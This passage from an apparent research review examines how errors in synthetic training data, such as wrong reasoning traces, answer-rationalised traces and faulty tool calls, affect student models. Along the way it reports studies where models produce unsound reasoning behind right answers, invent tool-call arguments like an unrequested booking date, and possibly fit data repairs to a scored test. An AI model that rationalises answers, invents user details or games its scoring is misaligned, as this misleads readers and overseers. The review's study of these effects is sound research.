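Here correct traces were about twice as good as wrong ones. The students had little ability to compensate for errors in the traces. At the other extreme, Qwen2.5-1.5B had already solved 53% of the competition problems and 69% of the school problems before fine-tuning, and it gained little from any of the mathematics data. Wrong traces seem to work nearly as well as correct ones when a student has the knowledge for a task but doesn't yet use it reliably.

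In the same work, training on wrong model-written solutions worked better than training on correct human ones. When trained on 594 solutions to school problems, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% if the solutions were human-written, 40% if they were model-written with wrong answers, and 38% if they were model-written with right answers. But the human solutions also differed in style. Gemma's initial loss on them was higher, so their wording was further from what it would have written.

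The researchers checked this by having a model reword human solutions to the competition problems without changing the content. Gemma-2-2B's score rose from 17% to 20%. Gemma-2-9B's rose from 30% to 37%, more than with any other data. Wording can therefore matter more than correctness, so comparing human and model solutions is a poor way to measure the harm that errors do. The effect is still relevant to synthetic data, because a fluent, familiar style could help a student model learn from an example whether or not its content is right.

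### Fewer errors or more data

Filtering out errors shrinks the training set, and the loss of data can outweigh the gain in accuracy. In *FLAMES*, Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) generated 150,000 mathematics problems and had Qwen2.5-Math-7B solve each one three times. They treated agreement among the three answers as a sign of reliability, and trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on sets chosen by different rules. The scores are averages over school and competition problems.

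| Rule for keeping a problem | Problems kept | Score | Score with 45,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers agree | 45,000 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| At least two agree | 90,000 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| Keep all, use the first solution | 150,000 | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| Keep all, use a majority solution if there is one | 150,000 | 73.7 | 69.8 |

The second and last rules differ only in 60,000 problems on which all three answers disagreed, so at most one answer to each can be right. Adding these problems raised the score by 1.7 points. When every rule had the same number of problems, the differences nearly disappeared. More accurate solutions to the same problems still raised the score slightly, from 73.0 to 73.7.

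In *FLAMES*, Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that covering more problems matters more than having reliable solutions, but their larger sets contain more examples as well as more problems. Yu, Liang and colleagues kept the number of traces roughly constant while varying the number of problems from 500 to 16,000, and their student models' scores hardly changed. The larger sets' advantage in *FLAMES* may therefore come from the amount of training data rather than the variety of problems, although the two studies used different student and teacher models.

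The teacher's quality had a larger effect than most of the filters. When a weaker model wrote the solutions for 50,000 problems, the student's score on competition problems fell from 56.4 to 49.3, while its score on the easier school problems rose from 82.5 to 85.1. The table shows that discarding two fifths of the problems was a bad way to improve the accuracy of solutions, but not that accuracy is unimportant.

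Wrong traces are most useful when correct ones are scarce. Yu, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 512 correct traces. Adding 2,560 wrong traces, five for each correct one, raised the average score from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as they increased the number of correct traces to 5,120. A developer could instead generate 2,560 more correct traces, which might have helped more.

*Hint Tuning*, by Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), trains reasoning models to write shorter solutions. A student trained on all 1,000 traces scored 50.0% on one competition and 53.3% on another, while one trained only on the 421 traces with right answers scored 43.3% and 33.3%. The 20-point advantage of using all the traces on the second competition may be luck, so this could be weaker evidence against filtering than it seems. Each competition has 30 problems, and every score in the comparison corresponds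 to a whole number of correct answers, which suggests a single attempt per problem. In the main results, which average 16 attempts, what appears to be the same student scored 59.4% and 32.7% after training on all the traces. Training on either set also lowered the student's score on the first competition, from 73.3%.

### Errors followed by corrections

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether a model can learn to notice its own errors by training on mistakes that each come with a correction. They used three small models on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. For multiplication, they studied the errors that models made after training on clean solutions and wrote a program that produced similar ones, such as a forgotten carry.

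They inserted one to four of these errors into 20% of the training solutions. They followed each false step with the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step. The loss covered the sentence and the correction but not the false step.

This gained less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku it gained about 10 points for two students and nothing for the third. The students had learned to catch the inserted errors, but they mostly failed on errors a model had made naturally. On Sudoku, the Qwen student flagged 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of those made by a copy trained on clean solutions. On multiplication, it flagged 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct an error, it wrote the same wrong result again.

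Wu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in the circumstances in which the inserted errors and the model's own errors occurred. The program put its errors in random places, while a model goes wrong where a calculation is difficult for it. At such a point, the wrong result is often still the model's most likely output, so a second attempt produces it again. The types of error don't explain the difference, since for multiplication the program could reproduce between 95% and 99% of the natural errors exactly, given 10,000 tries at each.

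Jin and colleagues trained their data-analysis agent in a similar way, on recoveries from a teacher's real mistakes. Real mistakes should be better training material than random ones, but a student that learns to recover from its teacher's mistakes may not learn to recover from its own. Students also respond so differently to inserted and natural errors of the same type that there is further reason for caution about experiments that add random errors to clean data.

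### Right answers from unsound steps

These experiments score mathematics by the final answer and code by tests, except for a few traces that people read by hand. Two student models that each solve 40% of the problems would therefore get the same score, even if one used unsound reasoning for a tenth of its right answers and the other for a third. Shares this large are realistic, given how many unsound solutions Mang and colleagues' annotators found. A student trained on wrong traces could keep nearly all of its gain in accuracy and still make more mistakes in its steps.

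Countdown is a partial exception. Its answer is the calculation itself, so a program that checks whether the calculation reaches the target also checks the part of the reasoning that matters. Correct traces also had by far their largest advantage on Countdown. Perhaps the other tests miss damage that Countdown reveals, or perhaps wrong traces were less useful on Countdown because the students knew so little about the game.

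## Experiments that check the student's reasoning step by step

A student's answers can improve while its reasoning gets worse. Researchers have found this by checking the individual steps a student writes. An LLM judge and clinicians checked the steps for medical questions, and a computer program checked them for artificial puzzles. Many of the faulty steps don't seem to be copies of the teacher's mistakes, so cleaner training data alone might not have prevented them.

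### An audit of medical reasoning

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. For each of 10,178 questions, the researchers collected two of the teacher's reasoning traces that reached the right answer.

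The researchers then had the student answer 1,273 other questions 64 times each and scored its most common answer to each. Training raised accuracy from 74.7% to 84.1% by this measure, and from 72.9% to 76.3% in single attempts with greedy decoding. The student's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely after training.

For the audit, the researchers took one trace per question and split it into steps. The judge, Kimi K2.6, saw the question, the correct answer and one step at a time. It labelled each step correct, wrong or uncertain, and was told to ignore how confident the step sounded. Two clinicians also labelled 450 steps, 150 from each source, without knowing which model had written them or how Kimi had labelled them. The table gives the share of steps labelled wrong, leaving out the uncertain ones.

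| Source of the traces | Kimi K2.6 | First clinician | Second clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 30.6% | 22.8% | 23.7% |
| Student after training | 50.3% | 35.8% | 36.6% |
| Teacher | 17.3% | 4.4% | 8.3% |

The clinicians flagged fewer steps than Kimi, but both found an increase of about 13 points. They gave the same label to 82% of the steps. A step counts as wrong if any claim in it is wrong, so the share of false claims is probably lower than these figures. In one example, the student chose the right option before and after training, but after training its step about another option confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

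The teacher's errors can't be the main cause, because its traces contained far fewer errors than the student's. If the student had copied the teacher's steps, errors included, its error rate would have fallen from 30.6% towards the teacher's 17.3%. Instead, it rose to nearly three times the teacher's rate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learned to write like an expert without gaining the knowledge to get each statement right.

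Results from a second teacher support this. When the researchers used traces from Qwen3-14B instead, the student's majority-vote accuracy rose only to 78.8%, and its rate of flagged steps rose only to 41.1%. This student had fewer flagged steps than the first teacher's student, even though Qwen3-14B's own steps were less reliable than the first teacher's. In a separate audit on 500 of the questions, Kimi flagged 31.5% of Qwen3-14B's steps.

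The answers could improve because picking one of four options takes much less knowledge than explaining the choice. Training turned 159 majority votes from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. In 123 of the 159, the right option had already been the student's second most common answer, so a modest shift in votes was enough to put it first.

### Controls and limits of the medical audit

Failed attempts don't explain the increase in flagged steps. On the 784 questions where the student's audited trace was right both before and after training, the rate still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. The increase also didn't depend on showing Kimi the correct answer. When the researchers hid it on 500 questions, the rate rose from 28.8% to 46.2%.

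The student's writing style also changed to smoother prose with fewer steps, and a step that contains more claims has more chances to be wrong. But a 15-point gap remained when the researchers cut all the traces into pieces with a fixed number of words, and a 19-point gap remained when they rewrote the old traces as prose and the new ones as outlines.

Every judge the researchers tried found an increase, but its size ranged from 7.7 to 19.8 points. Two smaller judges marked more than half of the steps as uncertain. If all those steps were correct, the increases these two judges found would shrink to 1.6 and 0.3 points, so the evidence comes mainly from Kimi and the clinicians.

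The researchers repeated the experiment with other students on 500 questions, this time scoring accuracy on a single trace per question.

| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flagged steps before | Flagged steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% | 74.4% | 29.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
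| Mistral-7B | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |

Mistral-7B, the weakest student, improved in both respects. Jiang and colleagues think the traces supplied basic competence that it lacked at the start. The improvement in its steps is uncertain, though, because Kimi gave no verdict on 14.9% of them after training, compared with 0.1% before. If all the undecided steps were wrong, the rate would be about 57% both times.

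Outside medicine, the pattern was weaker or absent. On school mathematics, the student's rate of flagged steps rose from 6.7% to 11.3% after training, with almost no change in accuracy, but the teacher's own rate was 8.8%, higher than the untrained student's. On school science questions, which need only short explanations, the rate hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to medical questions, where a short answer is weak evidence of whether a long explanation is true. They trained each student only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs.

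Part of the increase does come from the data. When the teacher kept failing on a question, the researchers showed it the correct option and asked it to reason towards that answer. This produced 870 traces, 4.3% of the total. When they retrained the student without these traces, the average increase per question on the first 500 test questions fell by about a quarter, from 16.0 to 11.8 points.

### Traces written with the answer already shown

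Showing a model the answer is a common way to get reasoning traces for problems it can't solve. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested how training on such traces affects a student model. They had Qwen3-8B write two sets of traces for the same 935 mathematics problems, first from the problem alone and then with the right answer and a request for reasoning that arrives at it. Every trace in both sets passed a final-answer filter. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-8B on different versions of the data and tested them on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

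| Training traces | Score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No further training | 95.2% |
| Answer hidden | 95.1% |
| Answer hidden, traces cut to the length of the answer-shown ones | 95.0% |
| Answer shown, model asked to reason towards it | 78.9% |
| Answer shown, model asked to derive it first | 90.7% |

Here, reasoning towards a known answer made the final answers themselves worse, lowering scores by an average of 16.2 points over three training runs. Scores did not fall on the easiest problems, but they fell by about 20 points on the two hardest levels and by 27 points on AIME, a harder competition.

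Lee and colleagues suspected that some traces rationalise, justifying a known answer instead of working it out. As a sign of this, they checked whether the answer appeared in the first fifth of each trace. It did in 47% of the answer-shown traces and 27% of the answer-hidden ones. A student trained on the 438 answer-shown traces with an early answer scored 64.2%, while one trained on the other 497 scored 86.2%.

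Training on the early-answer traces lowered the score by 29.8 points and training on the others lowered it by 8.6, but the two groups also contained different problems, which could have caused the gap. To check, the researchers trained two more students on the answer-hidden traces for the same groups of problems. These students scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the different problems didn't cause the gap.

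In a further test, the researchers deleted only the line where the answer first appeared in each early-answer trace, typically 1.4% of the text. The student's score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, recovering 83% of the loss. A single unsupported line can therefore cause most of the drop in score, even in a long trace that is otherwise unchanged.

The student trained on answer-shown traces picked up their habit of giving the final answer early. On test problems, where no model saw the answer, it did this in 49% of its traces, compared with 37% for the other student. It also failed to answer within the length limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports a similar effect for traces in which a model received hints when it got stuck. Students trained on more hints repeated themselves more and wrote more hints of their own.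 Removing 219 traces with heavy hinting and no progress mainly helped the student finish.

The most effective remedy is to hide the answer while the teacher writes and use it only to filter the results. If the teacher can't solve a problem without seeing the answer, the developer can ask it to derive the answer from scratch and state it only at the end. This instruction recovered 73% of the lost accuracy. Asking the teacher to justify the answer did far more harm than just showing it, since two neutral instructions that showed the answer without asking the teacher to reason towards it left losses of only 0.7 and 1.3 points.

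Developers still show teachers the answer. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), for example, the teacher sees the correct answer while repairing a student's faulty draft. Its instructions are to treat the answer as a hint for checking and not to invent facts to justify it. These instructions are close to asking for a derivation first, so they may prevent much, but not all, of the damage.

The loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points across eight models, each trained on its own traces. Qwen3-8B showed no clear loss on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. This fits the medical study, where the questions were also multiple-choice and the answers improved despite the 870 answer-shown traces. The harm in that study showed up only in the step audit, and Lee and colleagues didn't audit the steps on their multiple-choice tests.

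A rationalised trace is faulty even if every statement in it is true, because it contains a value before anything in the trace supports that value. The call that books a table for 13 June has the same fault, since nothing in the user's request supports the date.

### An earlier warning about right-answer traces

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) found that solutions with right answers can harm a student. The researchers fine-tuned a model on solutions by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then had it write its own. They identified spurious steps, meaning steps after which the model usually reached a wrong answer, and inserted them into solutions that still ended with the right one. A model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the model that wrote the originals, and it often produced more spurious steps itself.

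One explanation is that minimizing the fine-tuning loss raises the probability of both the spurious step and the valid step that follows it, so the student learns to treat the first as a reason for the second. The training solutions still reach the right answer, but the same spurious step may lead the student to a wrong answer on a new problem. The researchers also saw signs of this without inserting spurious steps. When they kept adding the model's own right-answer solutions for the same problems, accuracy on school mathematics eventually fell.

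Their remedy uses wrong solutions to find out which steps do harm. Let Qᵢ be the probability that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from step i, which the researchers estimate by sampling continuations. The value of the step is

Aᵢ = Qᵢ − Qᵢ₋₁

If 80% of continuations succeed before a step and only 20% succeed after it, the step has a value of −0.6. The researchers mostly used a version that found the step in each wrong solution where the chance of success was lowest. They then trained the model to prefer a correct solution over the part of the wrong solution up to that step. This improved the model about as much as training on eight times as much synthetic data.

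This method catches steps that lead to wrong answers, so it can miss false steps that still lead to correct ones. The false rule about average speed would get a good value on journeys whose parts take equal time, because every continuation from it reaches the correct answer. The method would probably miss many of the false medical statements for the same reason.

### Puzzles in which a program can check every step

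Judges of ordinary text make mistakes, so some researchers use artificial problems whose steps a program can verify. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models from scratch on generated school mathematics problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 of one organ, and the number of manatees in each salt marsh is three more than that. The reasoning trace must include the number of manatees in the marsh, 21, before the total number of organs.

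The program checks that each step uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the trace ends with the quantity the question asks for. In the manatee problem, two different quantities both equal 21, so a step that uses the wrong one still gets the right number, but the program can catch the error. The program doesn't check whether a step should have added or multiplied, so it can miss some errors.

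The researchers corrupted the training traces by either swapping each trace for one from an unrelated problem or shuffling all the words and numbers in the opening sentences. They kept the final answers correct. The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations. The table shows the share of test problems they answered correctly.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
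|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No traces, answers only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

None of the models trained on corrupted traces wrote a valid trace. Models trained on lightly shuffled traces answered as accurately as those trained on valid traces, because the rest of each trace was still useful. The model trained on swapped traces got most of its right answers on short problems and did worse than a model trained without traces. On problems with 20 or more operations, it was barely better than always answering 0, which is right about 15% of the time.

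The results for the model trained only on valid traces matter more for synthetic data. On problems with 15 operations, only 0.5% of its right answers came with an invalid trace. This share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, 51% of the invalid traces contained no error in form or arithmetic, so the program could detect them only by comparing them with the problem. If a developer used this model as a teacher on the longest problems and kept every trace with a right answer, nearly a third of the traces in the new dataset would be invalid.

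Maze experiments showed a similar decline. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models on the recorded steps of a search algorithm. Among correct solutions, the share with valid steps fell from 88% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 52% on the hardest ones. But swapped traces had a very different effect here. Models trained on them solved 83.3% of ordinary mazes, slightly more than the 79.9% with correct traces and far more than the 10.0% with no traces. So whether irrelevant steps help a model seems to depend heavily on the task.

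These experiments use traces that are far more broken than those from a teacher that makes subtle errors. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) came closer to subtle errors in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, where they fine-tuned pretrained models on readable but false traces. Each trace first named the type of question and then picked out the relevant facts. In one version of the data, both steps were wrong but the final answer was right.

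On questions about events that overlap in time, Qwen3-1.7B answered 63.9% correctly after training on wrong traces and 52.9% after training on correct ones. But after training on wrong traces it named the right type of question in only 20% of cases, compared with 47% after training on correct ones. The student had learned the wrong steps without needing them for its answers. With a larger student, Llama-3.1-8B, wrong traces slightly lowered answer accuracy, from 82.0% to 79.3%, and again harmed the steps much more than the answers. Wrong traces raised answer accuracy on some other datasets and lowered it on others, so their effect on answers follows no general rule.

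Further training that rewards right answers doesn't reliably repair the steps. In one of the maze models, it raised the share of solved mazes from 41% to 64%, but the share of those solutions with valid steps fell from 89% to 52%. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B this way on 40 tasks. On 17 of them, the training made it harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. A small amount of fine-tuning on good traces beforehand largely prevented this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) presents evidence for the opposite effect, arguing that such rewards can make mathematical reasoning more correct, though its theory covers only the problems used in training.

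### Why wrong traces can seem harmless

When Yu, Liang and colleagues trained students on traces with wrong answers, the students kept most of their gain in accuracy. The medical audit doesn't contradict this, because Yu, Liang and colleagues scored only final answers, while Jiang and colleagues also scored the statements that led to them. In both studies, training mostly helped students more consistently give right answers they had already reached some of the time. This can happen whether or not the statements leading to those answers are true.

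Lee and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile, since the loss they found did show up in final answers. The difference is probably in how the traces were produced. A trace with a wrong answer can still be a real attempt to find an unknown result, which the student can learn from. A rationalised trace has the right answer but doesn't show how to find it.

Another of Lee and colleagues' students, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, improved from 79.6% to 89.7% with answer-hidden traces but only to 82.4% with answer-shown ones, so it kept 28% of the gain. Yu, Liang and colleagues' students kept between 79% and 102% of their gain with wrong-answer traces. The comparison is rough because the students and tests differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a right answer is a poor sign that a trace is good for training.

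### When errors in the steps matter

False steps may do little harm if people use only the final answer and the answers stay accurate. They matter more when someone reads the explanation. For example, a doctor who sees the right diagnosis might still act on a false reason for ruling out another disease. After training, the medical student model used cautious words such as "may" and "likely" about as often as before, although many more of its steps were wrong, so its wording gave readers no extra warning.

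Faulty steps also matter when a model's traces are used to train the next model. Filtering the traces by final answer would still leave many of these steps in the data. Kimi flagged 50.3% of the medical student's steps overall and 40.5% in the traces that reached the right answer. A developer who filtered these traces by answer and trained a new student on them would be using data with more than twice the original teacher's error rate. The developer could not detect this from the first student's good test scores.

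In agent training, a step can also have its own consequences. If a tool call books a table for the wrong day, the booking exists whatever the agent writes at the end.

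## Tool-use studies that remove errors and retrain

Wrong tool calls are common in synthetic training data, and several research groups have removed them and retrained the student model. In most of these experiments, the student completed more tasks after retraining. There is much less evidence on whether it also learned when to call a tool and when to ask first.

### An early filtering experiment

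In *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind on student models with 7 billion parameters, which are weak by current standards. They used two datasets written with ChatGPT. ToolBench has about 125,000 examples built on real functions, often with unclear documentation, and up to five calls per request. ToolAlpaca has about 4,200 examples built on invented functions, with at most two calls per request.

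The researchers defined six criteria, three for the request and three for the recorded calls, and had GPT-3.5 apply them to both datasets. The table shows how many examples failed.

| Criterion | What it requires | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | The request contains every detail the task needs | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Coherence | The parts of the request belong together | 22.1% | 4.1% |
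| Solvability | The available tools can fulfil the request | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| Parameter alignment | The argument values match the request, with none missing or invented | 47.9% | 33.1% |
| Sufficiency | The calls cover everything the user asked for | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| Minimality | No call is unnecessary | 45.1% | 15.9% |
| Failed at least one | | 84.0% | 44.8% |

In one example with a missing argument, a user wants a shield logo for a friend's blog and gives its name, "The Creative Mind", but the recorded call is generate_shield(name=None). Another example has an invented argument, the same error as the made-up booking date. A user asks about the weather at "a specific location" without naming it, and the recorded call looks up San Francisco.

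The researchers also labelled 50 examples from each dataset by hand. On ToolBench, GPT-3.5 caught 95% of the faulty examples, and 89% of those it flagged were faulty. On ToolAlpaca, the figures were 90% and 74%. Correcting the datasets' error rates for GPT-3.5's mistakes gives about 79% for ToolBench and 37% for ToolAlpaca, though the correction is rough because it relies on only 50 examples per dataset.

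GPT-3.5 caught more of the incomplete ToolBench requests when it had to check for each necessary detail separately. When the researchers simply asked whether a request contained the necessary details, it caught 36% of the requests that didn't. When they had it list the details the task needed, such as a date, and copy each one from the request or mark it as missing, it caught 84%.

The researchers trained LLaMA-7B on different parts of ToolBench and measured how often it fulfilled new requests. They also scored each training example for usefulness by placing it in the original model's prompt as a worked example and checking how well the model handled seven test requests.

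| Training examples | Number | Requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,000 | 35% |
| Lowest usefulness scores | 10,000 | 24% |
| Highest usefulness scores | 10,000 | 43% |
| Met the three request criteria | 10,000 | 49% |
| Met all six criteria | 10,000 | 52% |
| Met all six criteria and had high usefulness scores | 10,000 | 54% |
| Full training set | 73,000 | 45% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend four or five points either way, so filtered examples were clearly better than random ones. Their advantage over the full set, 52% to 45%, is less certain because the intervals overlap. Checking only the requests produced most of the gain, perhaps because a flawed request usually leads to flawed calls.

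Filtering made no clear difference on ToolAlpaca. Student models trained on 2,000 filtered examples fulfilled 52% to 55% of requests, compared with 48% for those trained on 2,000 random examples and 56% for those trained on all 4,200. The test had only 100 requests, so the confidence intervals extend about ten points either way.

Neither experiment tests whether the student learns when to call a tool and when to ask for a missing detail. The filter discards incomplete requests instead of pairing them with a question, so the student gets no examples of asking. Iskander and colleagues also removed incomplete requests from the ToolBench test set, either by adding the missing details or by dropping the request. The higher scores therefore show that the student got better at fulfilling complete requests.

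### What else a filter changes

Filtering for correctness also tends to select shorter and easier examples. Suppose each call has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An example with one call passes the filter 80% of the time, and one with five calls passes 33% of the time. If the dataset started with equal numbers of both, 71% of the remaining examples would have one call. Comparing the filtered set with a random sample of the same size, as Iskander and colleagues did, doesn't correct for this. The shift could raise the student's score because simple examples are easier to learn from, or lower it because few long ones remain.

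Filtering can also change how varied the examples are, and Iskander and colleagues didn't measure this. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) shows that variety could matter a great deal. They generated 1,793 examples, favouring requests and argument values that differed from those they already had, and compared them with samples of the same size from two public datasets, ToolAce and APIGen. Argument values in ToolAce can be repetitive. For example, it mostly uses US dollars when a function needs a currency. A manual check of 100 examples from each source found them about equally correct.

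The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on each set and tested the resulting models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used function-calling test. The model trained on the varied data scored 85.2%, compared with 77.8% for ToolAce and 77.1% for APIGen. The sets also differ in other ways, such as which unsuitable functions each example offers, so variety may not explain the whole difference. But datasets that are about equally correct can evidently produce scores seven points apart. A filter that happens to remove repetitive examples could therefore raise scores by a similar amount even if removing the errors had no effect.

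### Seven planted errors

Researchers who damage clean data themselves know the correct version of every example. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *AutoDataBench*. They started with 40,001 function-calling examples, including some where the right response is to make no call, and damaged 16,877 (42%) of the full set with seven programmed corruptions. The table shows each corruption applied to the request "Book a table for four at Lucia's on 13 June".

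| Corruption | What it could do to the booking example | Times applied |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | The party size becomes the text "4" instead of the number | 1,516 |
| Missing argument | The call leaves out the date | 4,139 |
| Extra argument | The call includes a delivery address, which belongs to another function | 2,617 |
| Wrong function | The call only checks for free tables | 3,132 |
| Wrong value | The call books 20 June | 4,140 |
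| Faulty definition | The function's definition now requires a phone number, which the call lacks | 1,910 |
| Swapped request | The user now asks for a table for two somewhere else, but the call stays the same | 4,263 |

A program that compares a function call with the function's definition can detect wrong types, extra arguments and missing required ones, but not a wrong value or a swapped request, because those calls match the definition and conflict only with what the user wrote. These two types of corruption make up 39% of the total.

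The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on sets of 16,000 examples. The model scored 70.5% on a test built from the same source and 55.2% on BFCL when trained on a random selection from the damaged pool, and 81.7% and 60.2% when trained on a selection from the undamaged pool. But the researchers had also removed duplicates from the undamaged selection, checked it against the function definitions and balanced the types of request, so the gaps of 11 and 5 points don't measure the harm from the errors alone. Comparing models trained on the same 16,000 requests from before and after the damage would isolate that harm.

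Yuan and colleagues also asked seven leading language models to repair the damaged pool without telling them what was wrong with it. After each attempt, the models received the related-test score of a student trained on their data. Their best students averaged between 80.8% and 82.0% on that test, about the same as with clean data. On BFCL, whose scores the models never received, the students averaged between 57.3% and 59.4%, below the 60.2% from the clean selection. Some damage may have remained in the data, or the models may have fitted their repairs to the test whose scores they received.

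The corruptions are mostly random, while a real teacher model's errors tend to cluster on certain kinds of request. The corruptions also leave examples that contain no tool call unchanged, so the experiment can't show what happens when a dataset teaches a student to decline requests or ask questions when it shouldn't.

### Masking wrong steps in a trajectory

An agent's trajectory can contain dozens of steps, and discarding all of it because of one bad step wastes the good ones. *Loss masking* removes only the bad step from the training target. Each step n gets a weight mₙ, which is 1 if the student should imitate the step and 0 if it shouldn't:

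L = − Σₙ mₙ log p(stepₙ | task, earlier steps)

A masked step adds nothing to the loss, so training doesn't make it more probable. But it stays in the context that the student uses to predict later steps. Suppose an agent books a table for 13 June, the user objects that they never gave a date, and the agent cancels the booking and asks for one. Training with the first call masked teaches the student to cancel and ask in that situation, but not to make the call.

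*TL-Training* (2024) describes an early use of the method for tool calls. More than 17% of the examples in one tool-use dataset contained call errors, mostly because GPT models had written the data. The researchers excluded these errors from the training target.

*WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) applied masking to agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. An OpenAI agent attempted each of 1,326 tasks 16 times, and GPT-4o judged 13,338 of the resulting trajectories successful. A smaller model, o4-mini, then graded every step in these trajectories from 0 to 10, and fewer than half scored above 5, the threshold for counting as correct.

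The researchers trained one student on all 97,000 steps from a set of successful trajectories and another on only the 46,000 correct steps. On tasks from ten live websites, the student trained on all steps completed 29.9% on average. The student trained on correct steps completed 39.6% and scored higher on every site. It had less than half as much training data, so the amount of data can't explain its advantage. Training on only the correct steps also improved a 32-billion-parameter student's scores on two other sets of web tasks, from 14.5% to 20.4% on one and from 14.5% to 23.8% on the other.

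Many of the steps o4-mini marked down were probably inefficient rather than wrong. Its instructions were to think of three alternatives and lower the grade if one was better. Scrolling down a page, for instance, loses points if the answer is already on the screen. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to be more direct.

### Using the good steps of failed attempts

Developers usually discard an agent's failed attempts, even though many of the steps in them are sound. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, tried to use these attempts. They took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts from a public collection of coding trajectories, 61% of which had failed their tests. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each step as good, unnecessary or harmful. They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on different combinations of this data and tested it on SWE-bench Verified,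 a set of real software issues.

| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.0% |
| Failed attempts | 28.5% |
| Failed attempts, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| Successful attempts | 30.9% |
| Successful and failed attempts | 28.5% |
| Both, harmful steps masked in the failed ones | 32.2% |
| Both, harmful steps masked in all of them | 29.4% |

Training on failed attempts alone produced 90% of the gain from training on successful ones. This resembles the mathematics experiments, where student models also learned a lot from traces with wrong answers. But adding failed attempts to the successful ones lowered the score from 30.9% to 28.5%. When the harmful steps in the failed attempts were masked, adding those attempts raised the score to 32.2%.

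The improvement from 30.9% to 32.2% in a single comparison is weak evidence, because two students trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. The results for failed attempts alone are more convincing, because both students trained with masking did better than all three trained without it.

Masking helped even though Claude missed most of the harmful steps. On 444 steps that people had labelled, it caught 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. It flagged 7.1% of the steps in the failed attempts. If its error rates were the same on those attempts, about 15% of their steps were harmful, and training still included nearly three quarters of the harmful ones. A more accurate judge might therefore help more.

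Masking harmful steps in the successful attempts as well lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%, although masking steps in successful trajectories had helped the web agents considerably. Claude flagged only 4.1% of the steps in successful attempts, which seems too few to cause such a large drop, so some of the drop may be chance. Claude's flags were also often wrong, so some of the masked steps may have been useful.

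### Do students need to see mistakes?

Developers could also cut wrong steps out of a trajectory. The argument for leaving them visible is that a student model trained only on flawless trajectories has no examples of what follows a wrong call, so it may not learn to recover from its own.

Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, make this argument for small agents that analyse satellite data. They collected trajectories in which an agent failed and then recovered, and masked the failed steps. Their 4-billion-parameter agent scored 65.9% on a benchmark, compared with 43.8% for an untrained model eight times its size. But they also changed how the agent uses its tools and added reinforcement learning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the masked mistakes. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) describes the same idea for reasoning, with training only on the corrected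 continuation after a faulty start.

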